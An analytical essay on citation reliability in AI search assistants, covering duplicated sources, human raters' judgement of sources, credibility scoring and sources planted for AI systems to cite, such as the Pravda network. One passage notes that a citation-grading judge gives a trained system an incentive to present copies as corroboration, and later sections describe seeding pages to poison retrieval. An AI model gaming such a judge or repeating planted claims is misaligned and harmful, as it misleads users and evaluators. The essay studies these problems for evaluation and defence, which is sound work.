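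In two further medical cases, giving the model trial identifiers and telling it to combine evidence by trial reduced the error from four of five attempts to none. The model still gave credit to the independent trial. This is promising, but the evidence comes from only five clinical questions, since repeated attempts at the same question only show that a response is stable. Results for smaller models were mixed.

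Other experiments suggest that repetition alone persuades models. According to *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026), a study called GroupQA found that several paraphrases of one document could change a model's belief more easily than the same number of diverse documents.

Warning a model about copies may make it slightly too sceptical of evidence that isn't a copy. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) reports that this can happen, and cites an earlier study in which statements about sources reduced the influence of distinct documents by 0.04–0.12 on the log-odds scale, which lowers the odds by 4–11%. That is a small drawback if copies are common, as they seem to be. Zhao and colleagues audited answers from Tencent's search assistant and found that in about a third of them, several citations led to the same original source.

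Their model judge passes an answer on this point only if its cited support traces back to at least two independent original sources. When all the search results trace back to one source, no honest answer can pass, so a system trained on the judge's grades has an incentive to present copies as corroboration. Zhao and colleagues examined such questions separately to check for this behavior. This incentive is also a reason to let answers state openly that they rest on a single source.

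### Where AI systems differ from human authors

The resemblance is closest when a system cites pages it hasn't properly read. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) finds that models with web search often retrieve relevant evidence but answer from the search engine's snippets without opening the pages. Those answers are more likely to be out of date and to have unfaithful citations. Deep research systems also contain something like Greenberg's chains. Hirsch and colleagues compare the passing of information between these systems' components to a game of telephone, where a message gets garbled as it is passed along.

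AI systems may also repeat distortions that people have already published. If most of the papers that cite the 1980 letter leave out the hospital setting, a system that retrieves a few of them will probably leave it out too, and its citations will support what it writes. Baethge and Jergas warn that AI may propagate quotation errors. The studies above make this plausible, since they show that distorted citations are common and that models tend to accept repeated claims, but they don't measure how often it happens.

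Volume is a clearer difference. The beta amyloid literature took about fifteen years to accumulate its 675 citations, and a few deep research reports can contain as many. Most AI answers are also private, so no later researcher can collect them and publish a correction. Checking every citation by hand is unrealistic, but a small random sample reveals a lot when errors are frequent. If a share *e* of an answer's citations are misleading, the chance that *n* checks find at least one is

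1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

An evaluator who checks five citations would find at least one major error 34% of the time at the 8.0% rate for medical journals. At the 30.6% rate of misrepresented sources that Seo and colleagues measured in AI answers, the figure is 84%. The two rates come from different standards, so they don't allow a fair comparison between people and machines. The calculation also assumes that errors are spread evenly among answers. If they cluster in a few bad ones, finding no errors in a sample is weaker evidence about the answer being evaluated.

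Scientists have reputations to protect and models don't, but this difference may matter less than one would expect. Error rates in journals have stayed level for about forty years even though authors sign their papers. Developers have reputations too, but a user who never opens the citations won't hold a bad one against them.

A developer can record which pages an AI system opened and what text it received, whereas nobody can look up whether a human author read a paper before citing it. An interface could show this record next to each citation, so that evaluators could start with the sources the system had seen only as a snippet.

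## How well people judge the sources they are shown

After finding the original source, an evaluator still has to decide how much to trust it. Raters and users often judge it by a page title, a web address and a short quotation.

### What WebGPT's raters had to do

OpenAI gave the people who compared WebGPT's answers a detailed procedure. For each pair of answers, they had to:

1. read the first answer and its references
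2. rate how trustworthy those references were
3. mark how well supported each claim was and whether it was relevant
4. do the same for the second answer
5. compare the two for unsupported information, irrelevant information, usefulness and coherence
6. decide which answer was better overall.

In the study by Nakano and colleagues, a claim counted as supported if it was common knowledge or a reliable reference backed it up. The researchers did not require raters to do their own research, because they thought this would be difficult and subjective. A comparison took about ten minutes on average. The 56 contractors who supplied the data usually had at least an undergraduate degree, and five of them produced about half of it.

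Raters agreed with the researchers 74% of the time and with one another 73% of the time. Two people who guessed at random would agree about half the time, so this is moderate agreement. If two raters each pick the better answer with probability *q*, and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

If two raters make mistakes independently, agreement of 73% means that each is right about 84% of the time. But mistakes about sources are often not independent. If a professional-looking website fools both raters, they agree and are both wrong, so a high agreement rate is poor evidence that raters judge sources well.

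Training used only the final comparison, and the researchers merged "much better" with "better". If a rater marked one reference as untrustworthy and two claims as unsupported, but still preferred the answer because it was more useful, the reward model would learn only that the answer won. For most of the project, raters could skip every step except the final comparison in 90% of tasks, so there was often no other data to train on.

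Nakano and colleagues tried training the reward model to predict some of the other ratings as well, but this didn't significantly improve its accuracy in predicting which answer people preferred. The extra ratings might still have been useful for finding answers that rest on bad sources, but the researchers didn't test this.

Nakano and colleagues report that WebGPT sometimes quoted highly unreliable sources. In their example, from TruthfulQA, WebGPT was asked whether a wish made after a dream would succeed, and it answered that the power of thought can make wishes come true. They suspect that the question was too different from those in its training data. They also observe that WebGPT didn't seem to pick up much of the nuance in their rules on trustworthiness, which isn't surprising if most of the raters' judgments about sources never reached the model.

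OpenAI required only some of its WebGPT raters to search, and those raters saw no references. They were new contractors, hired to compare WebGPT's answers with popular answers from Reddit, and OpenAI told them to use a search engine to check any claim that wasn't obvious to them. It had removed the references from WebGPT's answers to make the comparison fairer.

### How fact-checkers approach an unfamiliar site

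In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) studied how skilled people judge unfamiliar sources. They watched ten professional fact-checkers, ten historians with PhDs and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate live websites. They chose these groups because they expected them to be good at it.

In one task, fact-checkers, historians and students judged information about bullying on the websites of two medical groups. The American Academy of Pediatrics is the largest professional organization of pediatricians in the world. The American College of Pediatricians is a much smaller advocacy group that opposes homosexuality, and its article argued that programmes against bullying LGBT students amount to special treatment. According to Stanford News' *Stanford scholars observe 'experts' to see how they evaluate the credibility* (2017), the fact-checkers easily identified the smaller group's position.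 Most of the historians thought both sites were reliable, and the students overwhelmingly judged the advocacy group's site the more reliable.

The historians and students mostly stayed on the site and looked for signs of quality there, which the researchers call vertical reading. They were impressed by a professional name and logo, a web address of the kind nonprofits use, or a long list of scholarly references, all of which the site's publisher controls. The fact-checkers glanced at the site, then opened new tabs to find out what others reported about the organization. This method, lateral reading, relies on information that is much harder for the publisher to control.

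In another task, participants had to find out who had paid the legal fees of students who sued California over teacher tenure. A Silicon Valley entrepreneur had financed the case, which cost more than $1 million, but news reports didn't always mention the funding source. The fact-checkers again did best. They also practised "click restraint", reading through the search results before opening any. Some historians and students left the original site but then clicked on the top result.

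The study was small, and fact-checkers do this kind of work every day, so it can't show how much of their advantage came from lateral reading itself. The result is still a warning for anyone who asks raters to grade references, because a rater who sees only "American College of Pediatricians" and a web address has less information than the historians had, and nothing in the name suggests a problem.

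### When searching makes a false story more believable

Telling people to search for more information, which lateral reading might seem to support, can make them more likely to believe misinformation. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) found this in five experiments, reported in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*. They showed Americans popular news articles, usually within two or three days of publication, and asked whether each was true. Six professional fact-checkers judged the same articles, and the researchers took their most common verdict as correct.

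The first four experiments measured how much the prompt to search changed the share of people who rated a false or misleading article as true:

| Experiment | Comparison | Increase in "true" ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People asked to search and people not asked | 5.7 percentage points |
| 2 | The same people before and after searching | 7.1 points |
| 3 | As in experiment 2, but 3–6 months after publication | 6.6 points |
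| 4 | As in experiment 2, with articles about COVID-19 | 6.7 points |

In the first experiment, searching raised the share of people who believed a false article from roughly 30% to 36%. In the second, 17.6% of those who had correctly rated an article as false switched to "true" after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed an article switched to "false".

People who rate an article twice might change their answer only because they have thought about it again. This can't explain the results of the first experiment, which compared separate groups. The other three experiments had similar results, so second thoughts probably don't fully explain them.

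The researchers think this happens because many searches end up in a data void, a topic on which search engines return little reliable information. Most false stories never receive a fact-check, and mainstream outlets may not cover the subject at all. Low-quality outlets copy stories from one another, so a search can return several pages that seem to confirm the original. They also repeat distinctive phrases, so anyone who searches for one is likely to find the pages that use it.

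In the fifth experiment, participants installed browser software that recorded the top ten Google results they saw. The search effect was concentrated among people who saw lower-quality results. This is consistent with those results causing the effect but doesn't prove it, because the researchers didn't decide who saw which results. People choose their own search terms, and those who choose poor ones may also be more easily persuaded.

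Searching also increased belief in true stories from low-quality outlets, while its effect on true stories from mainstream outlets was inconsistent. So searching may have made people more willing to believe low-quality outlets, whether or not the story was true.

*COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* found the opposite effect. In that study, 104 participants rated the credibility of misleading videos before and after searching online. The average rating of the content fell from 2.2 to 1.9, where a higher score means more credible. The viewers seem to have been doubtful from the start, and there may have been more reliable information about the videos' claims than about a news story published two days earlier. The two results are compatible if the effect of searching depends mainly on what information is available.

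Aslett and colleagues tested whether telling ordinary people to search helps. They did not test the fact-checkers' method of looking for information about the publisher and choosing carefully among the results. A person who pastes in a headline may find only copies of the same story.

The same problem could affect people who check AI answers. If a retrieval system drew a claim from a data void, an evaluator who searches for it using the answer's wording will probably find the same pages and may mistake them for independent confirmation. Searching for the publisher's name, or for the subject in neutral terms, should reduce this risk, although Aslett and colleagues did not compare ways of searching.

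### Whether people prefer answers with well-matched citations

Citations may influence which answer raters prefer, even if the raters never judge a source directly. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on this from about 12,650 votes on 13 models, collected over seven weeks. The votes came from a public website where anyone could ask a question, read answers from two anonymous AI systems with web search and vote for one.

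In *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set up a similar site for questions about scientific literature. Most of the analysis uses votes from researchers in the natural sciences, healthcare, engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. The 102 researchers in the first phase had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and received an hour of training.

Both teams estimated how features of an answer relate to its chance of winning. They used a model of the form

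log odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + …

where each *d* is the difference between the two answers on one feature, such as the number of citations, and each coefficient *β* shows how strongly that feature goes with winning. A positive coefficient means that voters tended to prefer answers with more of the feature.

| Feature | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
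| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154 (combined with contradicting ones) |
| Citations that contradict the claim | No significant effect | See above |
| Length of the answer | 0.334 | 0.141 |

In Search Arena, irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones. If two answers are otherwise equal, the one that leads by one unit in either type of citation, on the study's normalized scale, has a 57% chance of winning. In SciArena, an answer with the same lead has a 54% chance of winning if the citations are supporting and a 46% chance if they are irrelevant or contradicting.

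The evidence is too weak to conclude that ordinary users can't tell good citations from bad ones. Miroyan and colleagues describe their analysis as purely correlational, so answers with more irrelevant citations may also have had other qualities that voters liked. A language model classified the citations by relevance in a sample of about 800 conversations. If it sometimes misclassified supporting citations as irrelevant, that would push the coefficients for the two kinds of citation closer together. Many of the irrelevant citations were also not obviously wrong. Some pages were loosely related to the claim, and some answers inferred slightly more than their source supported, so a voter would usually have had to open the page to notice the problem.

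Search Arena's users also tended to prefer answers that cited technology sites, blogs and social media, and to vote against those that cited Wikipedia. These effects were small (0.057 to 0.073 in either direction). The researchers read some of the losing answers and found that the Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or too old for a question about current events. The preference may therefore have had more to do with relevance than credibility.

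Expertise may explain why the voters in SciArena seemed to care more about whether a citation fitted. A researcher who knows the literature may recognize that a cited paper is about something else without looking it up. When two researchers from similar fields judged the same pairs of answers, they agreed 82% of the time. In Search Arena, outside experts agreed with the user's vote 68% of the time, excluding ties, but this comparison is unfair to the users because only they knew exactly what they had wanted from the answer.

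The task also differed. SciArena gave both models the same 30 extracts from scientific papers and removed most of the formatting, so the answers varied less in source quality and appearance. People who ask about the state of research on a subject also want to know which papers to read. Citations are therefore part of the answer, and a wrong one matters more to them than to someone who wants a recipe.

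Some of the difference may come from method. SciArena put irrelevant and contradicting citations in one category, so a strong dislike of contradictions could have made the result for the whole category negative. The two teams also used different models to label the citations. Neither study can separate these explanations. A direct test would show the same pairs of answers to researchers and to ordinary users, and have one team label all the citations. I lean towards a mixture of expertise and task as the explanation, but no published figure here settles it.

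### Trust in links that few people check

An experiment can avoid some of these problems by assigning citations at random. Ding, Facciani and colleagues did this in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*. Their 303 participants each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. The citations were either pages that Google had returned for the answer or links from other participants' questions.

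People trusted answers more when they had citations, but five citations didn't increase trust more than one. Random links earned less trust than relevant ones, although the abstract reports that even random links increased trust compared with no links. The relevant links weren't necessarily good evidence either, because the software searched for them after the chatbot wrote its answer, and nobody tested whether the linked pages supported the answer.

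Each citation appeared as a number in brackets, and participants could see the web address by moving the mouse over the number. The researchers counted this as checking the citation. Even by that generous definition, participants checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or 9.8%.

Participants gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they checked. The researchers expected this, on the theory that people check what they already distrust. Seeing an irrelevant address could also have lowered their trust. The experiment can't separate these explanations because participants chose when to check. When they checked random links, their average trust was 7.55, about the same as the 7.73 for answers without citations. This suggests that a quick look can remove the undeserved trust a bad link adds, but participants checked few answers.

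### Evidence written to mislead

Evidence written to fit a false claim is harder to dismiss than the irrelevant links in that experiment. Yan, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating GenAI-powered Evidence Pollution for Out-of-Context Misinformation Detection*, studied claims that pair a genuine photograph with a caption about a different event. They had GPT-4 write short texts supporting or refuting each caption, used an image generator to make matching pictures, and mixed these with real search results.

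Twenty participants judged ten false claims before and after seeing the generated evidence. They reversed 41.84% of their initially correct judgments. They recognized 29.83% of the generated texts and 73.79% of the generated pictures as AI-made.

How much can such a small sample show? Twenty people and ten claims give at most 200 judgments. If these were all independent, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points. But some claims are easier to fake evidence for than others, so judgments about the same claim tend to go the same way. The effective number of judgments is

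n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where *n* is the total number, *m* is the number of judgments per claim and *ρ* measures how similar judgments about the same claim are, from 0 to 1. If *ρ* is 0.2 (an invented value), the 200 judgments are worth about 42, and the margin grows to 15 points. If everyone reacts to a claim in the same way, they are worth only ten, and the margin is about 31 points.

The study is therefore good evidence that generated material can change correct judgments, but not of how often it does so elsewhere. Some participants may have changed their minds simply because they answered twice. All ten claims were false, so the study can't show whether people would reject true claims just as easily after reading evidence against them.

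Automated detectors had similar trouble. The accuracy of one, called SNIFFER, fell from 88.9% to 76.4% on the larger of two test sets. Warning it that the evidence might be polluted raised accuracy to 79.5%. Keeping only evidence from the million most popular websites lowered accuracy to 73.7%, because this let in social media posts and removed some small local newspapers. The researchers' own method brought accuracy back to 88.8%, mainly by comparing each text with the photograph instead of the caption it had been written to match. An evaluator can likewise check evidence against something it wasn't written to match, though a text-only answer has no photograph.

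### What improves people's judgments

None of these studies tested whether giving people more time helps them judge sources better. Accounts differ on how fast the fact-checkers were. Stanford News reports that they were the fastest group, whereas Digital Promise, an education organization, reports that they spent longer on search results and were slower to reach a conclusion. In both accounts they were the most accurate group, which probably had more to do with how they used their time than with how much they had.

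Raters also need permission to leave the page, since lateral reading is impossible without it. However, when people were encouraged to search, belief in false articles rose by about six or seven percentage points. Instructions should therefore explain what to look for, such as who runs a site, who funds it and what independent sources report about it. They should also warn raters that several pages with the same wording may have a single origin.

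Training might teach raters these habits, but the studies above don't show how much it helps. Wineburg's group compared the 45 participants before any teaching based on the fact-checkers' methods, and planned to start piloting college lessons on those methods in January 2018. OpenAI gave WebGPT's raters a video, detailed instructions and a paid trial period, and the first 102 researchers in SciArena had an hour of training. Everyone in those two groups was trained, so we can't tell from their agreement rates how much the training helped.

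Knowledge of a subject helps people see whether a paper supports a claim, but it doesn't necessarily help them find out who is behind an unfamiliar website. The researchers in SciArena favoured citations that fitted the claim, with coefficients of 0.155 for supporting citations and −0.154 for the rest, although their expertise may not be the reason. The historians had PhDs and still trusted the advocacy group's website. A developer could ask specialists to judge whether sources support the claims, and people trained in lateral reading to judge whether the sources are reliable, though none of these studies tested this.

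Looking up sources can take less time than checking claims. If an answer has 20 citations from eight publishers, and looking up each publisher takes three minutes, the total is 24 minutes. The same publishers will appear in other answers, so a team that records its findings can show later raters a rating beside each source.

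## Scoring sources for credibility

A source score condenses what lateral reading found about a publisher into a number or grade for how far readers can rely on it. This lets software use the findings too, but detail is lost. For example, a newspaper with careful court reporting and an unreliable health column gets a single grade for both.

### How scores are made

The most familiar scores come from expert raters. Organizations such as NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) have people read a news site, find out who owns it, and check how often fact-checkers have caught it publishing falsehoods. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings and found generally high correlations, meaning that raters mostly agree on which sites are better than others. But raters who rank sites in the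 same order can still set different cutoffs for what counts as reliable, and raters who look for the same things will tend to miss the same problems.

Some people reject the ratings altogether. In November 2024, Brendan Carr, soon to become chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, wrote to Google, Apple, Meta and Microsoft to ask about their use of NewsGuard. He accused NewsGuard of taking part in censorship, which it denied.

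Link-based scores need no raters. In PageRank, the method Google started with, a page inherits part of the score of every page that links to it:

score(p) = (1 − d) / N + d × Σ score(q) / links(q)

Here *N* is the number of pages, the sum runs over all pages *q* that link to *p*, links(*q*) is the number of links on *q*, and *d* is a constant, usually 0.85. The score measures prominence, which is related to reliability but not the same. People also link to pages they want to mock, and publishers can buy links.

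A third approach scores sources by agreement. Software rates claims higher when many good sources make them, then rates sources higher when they make many highly rated claims, and repeats both steps until the scores settle. Copying undermines this method, because five sites that repeat one error raise each other's scores and make the one correct site look unreliable.

Finally, a language model can estimate the score. Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, built a system that starts with ten article titles and the Wikipedia summary of an outlet, runs 42 searches about it, and writes a description of its history, ownership and record. A further step turns the description into a grade. The grade was right for 70% of outlets that people had already labelled as high, medium or low in credibility. In one case, a model was asked whether the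 British deficit had come down under the Conservatives. It had evidence from the fact-checking charity Full Fact that the deficit had fallen, but it gave the wrong answer because it relied on a site called Tax Research UK, which the system had wrongly described as highly reliable.

### Which sources models favour without a score

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) ran an early test of what influences a model's answer when web pages disagree. They collected contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and real passages arguing for each answer. They showed a model one "yes" passage and one "no" passage and recorded which one its answer agreed with. A passage's win rate is the share of these pairings in which the model's answer agreed with it.

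A passage's win rate depended most on how closely it matched the question. Passages won substantially more often when the researchers added an opening sentence saying that the text was about the question. Adding scientific references or a more objective tone, which people tend to take as signs of reliability, made no difference or lowered the win rate. When the researchers asked the models to rate how convincing a passage was, the ratings had little to do with how often it won.

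These results cover models from 2023, including Llama 2 and GPT-4, and the text of a page. Wan and colleagues did not include web addresses or publication dates, so a model usually had little way to tell a health agency from a blog.

Later tests did name the source, and models turned out to care about it. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models two tables that disagreed on one fact about a made-up person, building or event. They measured how much the answer moved when they attributed the tables to invented sources:

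preference = P(A | with sources) − P(A | without sources)

where P(A) is the probability the model gives to the answer in table A. The models generally favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over named individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers.

That ranking is sensible, but repetition reversed it. When two social media accounts each had their own copy of a table, all 13 models favored them over the government agency, with an average shift of 34 percentage points. When the researchers put both account names above a single copy, the shift was only 6 points and the models still favored the agency. When one account's table appeared twice, the shift was 30 points. So the models were responding mostly to repeated text and hardly at all to the number of sources.

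Telling models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Combining extra training with a prompt about credibility worked better. In one small model, this combination cut the effect of repetition by nearly 80% and kept most of the original preferences. In these tests, models had to choose between tidy tables without reasoning first, so the results may not apply to a system that reads whole web pages.

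More realistic tests gave similar results, at least on the strength of the preferences. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) tested 12 models from six providers and found that several had strong, predictable preferences for particular sources. These preferences could outweigh the content and persisted even when the prompt told the models to avoid them. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) followed 12 models as they searched for things like a product to buy, a hotel to book or a paper to cite. Some options met one requirement fewer than their rivals. When the worse option came from a favoured source and the better one from a disfavoured source, the models picked the worse one about two-thirds of the time. They almost never picked it when the sources were swapped.

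In that study, relabelling an item with a favoured source was enough to raise its chances. This was partly because models filled in missing information with preconceptions about the source. Supplying the information reduced the preference, and so did a prompt that countered the preconceptions. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that preferences persist despite prompting, since a preference can weaken without disappearing.

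What a model says about a source's credibility is a poor guide to which sources it favours in practice. Schuster and colleagues also asked their models which of two sources was more credible, and compared the answers with the models' behaviour in 195 cases. The stated and observed preferences agreed in 139 cases, though the stated preference was usually stronger, and were opposite in 38. A developer who wants to know which sources a system favours should therefore look at its choices.

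### Ways to use a score

The simplest use of credibility scores is filtering, which drops every document from a low-scoring source before the model reads anything. An allowlist is the strict version, which limits the system to approved sources.

Reranking is gentler. Ge and colleagues add credibility to the ordinary relevance score:

s = relevance + β × credibility

The constant *β* sets how much credibility counts, and they used 0.8. They also tried a version that rounds credibility to 0 if it is below 0.3 and to 1 otherwise. Here are both versions applied to three conflicting passages, with invented scores between 0 and 1:

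| Passage | Relevance | Credibility | s with β = 0.8 | s with rounded credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplement shop: "Magnesium improves sleep" | 0.95 | 0.10 | 1.03 | 0.95 |
| Newspaper: "Magnesium helped older adults fall asleep sooner" | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.60 |
| Medical review: "Trials found no clear effect on sleep" | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.32 | 1.40 |

Ranking by relevance alone puts the shop first and the review last, and the formula reverses that order. With rounding, the newspaper ranks above the review, because both now count as fully credible and the newspaper's wording is closer to the question. The order also changes with *β*. The newspaper ranks above the review when *β* is below about 0.67, and the shop does too when *β* is below about 0.44. The formula doesn't determine the right value of *β*, so developers have to tune it on questions with known answers.

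The formula can also promote a useless page. A respected journal's article on magnesium in soil might have a relevance of 0.40 and a credibility of 0.95, for a total of 1.16. It would rank above the shop, even though only the shop discusses sleep.

A system can instead keep all the passages and weight them while it generates the answer. One crude way is to add up the credibility scores of the passages that support each answer. In the magnesium example, "yes" gets 0.10 + 0.60 = 0.70 and "no" gets 0.90 from the review, so "no" wins, whereas a simple count would favor "yes" two to one. Copies can still change the result. If three more shops, each with a credibility of 0.10, repeat the slogan, "yes" reaches 1.00 and wins.

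Alternatively, the developer can put a description of each source next to its passage and let the model decide how much weight to give it. Schuster and colleagues mention earlier work that trained models specifically to consider credibility as they write. Or the interface can show the score to the evaluator, who then decides how much weight to give the source.

### Testing the methods on conflicting evidence

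Ge and colleagues compared several of these methods on their dataset, CONFACT. They started with 3,180 claims that fact-checkers had judged true or false, turned each into a yes-or-no question, and collected the top ten Google results. GPT-4 found pages on both sides for 611 of the claims, and human annotators confirmed the conflict for 287 of these.

The annotators also rated the sources, judging 95.8% of mainstream news sources to be neutral or better. But professional raters considered about 30% of those outlets unreliable, according to the paper's appendix.

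The researchers tested three small open models, Llama 3.1, Qwen-2 and Mistral, each with seven or eight billion parameters. Plain accuracy is misleading here because 236 of the 287 confirmed conflicts have the answer "no", so a program that always answers "no" is right 82% of the time. A better measure is macro-F1, which scores the "yes" and "no" questions separately and averages the two. On that measure, always answering "no" gets only about 45 out of 100. A majority vote among the passages, ignoring their sources, scored 49, which is hardly better.

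These are the macro-F1 scores when the models answered directly. "Mixed" means the system used MBFC where it could and machine-written descriptions for other outlets.

| Use of source information | Llama 3.1 | Qwen-2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8 | 67.8 | 67.9 |
| Filtering, MBFC | 63.0 | 67.8 | 68.2 |
| Filtering, mixed | 58.7 | 65.7 | 66.3 |
| Reranking, MBFC | 60.5 | 61.7 | 64.1 |
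| Reranking, mixed | 64.2 | 66.1 | 67.9 |
| Description beside each passage, MBFC | 66.5 | 68.1 | 69.8 |
| Description beside each passage, mixed | 68.1 | 68.1 | 70.8 |

Only the descriptions helped all three models. Filtering by MBFC's ratings changed very little (Qwen-2's score was the same to two decimal places), probably because few of the passages the model would have read came from low-rated outlets. Reranking by MBFC's ratings made every model worse. One reason Ge and colleagues give is that the most credible source often isn't the one with the relevant evidence. They add that a single number leaves out most of what a description contains, and that strict filtering can remove counter-evidence.

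The paper claims that source information raised Llama's F1 by ten points on the larger set of 611 claims, but its results don't support this. Llama's best score with source information was 69.3, compared with 66.1 for the same way of answering without it and 68.5 for the best method without it. Across the three models and both sets of claims, the best result with source information beat the best result without it by 0.5 to 2.6 points. The researchers tried 14 methods with source information and only four without, so comparing the best of each favours source information. I read this as weak evidence that descriptions help and fairly good evidence that reranking by a curated score isn't a safe default.

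Ge and colleagues also had four language-technology researchers judge ten claims each in three conditions. The participants were right 49.45% of the time with no information about the sources, 50.34% with MBFC's descriptions, and 48.47% when machine-written descriptions were added. Ge and colleagues conclude that curated background raises accuracy and that machine-written background adds noise. They may be right, but with 40 judgments per condition, a single judgment is worth 2.5 percentage points, more than any of the differences between conditions. The test is too small to establish whether showing scores to evaluators works.

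It also fits poorly with the models' results, where the machine-written descriptions did harm only when the system used them to filter, not when they appeared beside the passages. An error in a description presumably does less damage if the reader can still check it against the passage.

### What AI assistants cite in practice

Half of the citations in Seo and colleagues' audit went to blogs, social media and company pages. This can go wrong when the questions are political. In October 2026, reporters for NPR's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026) asked ChatGPT and Gemini 37 questions about ten close US House races. ChatGPT cited a network of 37 partisan websites in 19 of its answers, and 17 of those answers cited a site posing as a local news outlet. One such site, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about the same Democratic candidate.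 ChatGPT often cited the network alongside better sources, such as Ballotpedia. When NPR asked about five candidates for city councils in Michigan, ChatGPT cited the network every time.

Gemini never cited it. Google's search results didn't show the sites on the first page either, so the difference may come from the search engine rather than the model's judgment. That would fit Seo and colleagues' finding that the search system has more influence than the model. Gemini also declined to answer seven of the questions. NPR asked each question once and chose races the network covered, so "about half" isn't the rate for political questions in general.

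Complaints come from the other side of politics too. In Fox News' *Conservatives say AI chatbots are being weaponized with left-wing media bias*, the Media Research Center, a conservative advocacy group, argues that chatbots rely on left-leaning outlets. The article's main example is one question about a Democratic Senate candidate. Gemini and ChatGPT mentioned the controversy over his old online posts only in general terms, and Gemini cited CNN and left out Fox's own report. One question can't establish a political lean, but the complaint deserves a proper test because Schuster and colleagues cite research on news citations that found a strong political influence on which outlets models select.

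### Objections to source scores

A reliable outlet is sometimes wrong where a less reliable one is right. As a made-up example, suppose a newspaper answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly and a blog 70%, and they disagree on one. If their errors are independent and both answers were equally likely beforehand, there is an 89% chance that the newspaper is right. That is a good reason to favour it, but a system that always does so will be wrong in about one such dispute in nine. A credibility score should therefore set the starting point, and the evidence in the passage should be able to overturn it. This is easier if the system also shows the evaluator passages from low-scoring sources.

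Credibility also depends on the subject. Schuster and colleagues cite a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, although the models they tested mostly ranked newspapers above individuals. A supplement shop is the best source for its own prices but a poor one on sleep. Ge and colleagues give each outlet a single rating, which can't capture such differences. Scoring sources separately on each subject would help, but it would take much more work.

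New and local sources often have no score. The sites that NPR investigated went online on September 15, and ChatGPT was citing them about six weeks later, before most raters would have reviewed them. An honest local newspaper that started on the same day would have been unrated too. Rejecting every unrated source would exclude that newspaper, while accepting them all would let in the fake sites. Yan and colleagues' popularity filter also removed small local newspapers. A better option is to label such sources as unrated and have someone look up who runs them, starting with any that are the only support for an important claim.

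Allowlists have a wider version of this problem, because no list covers everything people ask about. They work reasonably well in a field like medicine, where recognized institutions have written about most common questions. For a city council race, there may be no approved source that covers the candidates. The system then has to decline to answer or use sources outside the list. Declining is often right, and the system can explain that it found no independent reporting, but users will leave a product that declines too often for one that doesn't.

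The objection I find hardest to answer is that whoever sets the scores partly decides which publishers get read. A mistake or political bias in one widely used list would spread to every system that relies on it. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that any bias in MBFC carries over to their work. Schuster and colleagues think trust in institutions is generally good, but point out that lobbyists can capture them and that marginalized people are sometimes more credible about their own situation than the official account.

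Publishing the criteria, using several independent raters and letting users see or change the list would all limit this power without removing it. Doing without scores wouldn't remove it either, because the models in these experiments already favoured some sources over others. Nobody chose those preferences deliberately and publishers can't appeal against them, whereas a published score gives people something specific to dispute.

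## Recognizing sources planted for AI systems to cite

A source score can't help with a website nobody has reviewed yet, and anyone who wants AI systems to repeat a claim can start a new site. Governments and companies both use seeding, or publishing pages so that AI systems will retrieve and cite them. An evaluator who opens a planted page will usually find that it contains the quoted words and supports the claim, because somebody wrote it for that purpose.

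### Why planted pages get cited

Retrieval favours pages that match the question. On a common subject, a planted page competes with many honest pages that match equally well. If *p* planted pages and *g* honest pages match a question equally well and the system picks among them at random, the expected share of planted pages in its selection is

p / (p + g)

Five planted pages make up 1% of the pool if there are 495 honest pages, half of it if there are five honest pages, and all of it if there are none. Search engines also consider a site's reputation, which helps honest pages where they exist.

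Made-up events start out with little reliable coverage because honest outlets don't report on things that never happened. Aslett and colleagues described such gaps in coverage, which are called data voids. Fact-checkers may fill them later.

### The Pravda network

The best-known political case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites unrelated to the old Soviet newspaper. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed it in February 2024 and traced it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The sites only republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers, in dozens of languages. NewsGuard counted 150 sites, while *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a new language model, puts the total at over 190. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in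 2024.

Hardly anyone reads the Russian network's sites. Two of the English-language ones had about 1,000 visitors a month each, compared with 14.4 million for the Russian state broadcaster RT. The American Sunlight Project inferred that the network might be publishing for AI systems instead of people, and called this "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model). *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists by the researchers who coined the term, refers only to the network's "potential intent". Low readership has other possible explanations, such as a contractor being paid per article.

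Some readers may come across the network's claims without seeing its name. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reports that Wikipedia contributors had used the network's sites as sources. ChatGPT and Gemini also drew on its articles without mentioning the Russian connection, even when other sources in the same answer documented it.

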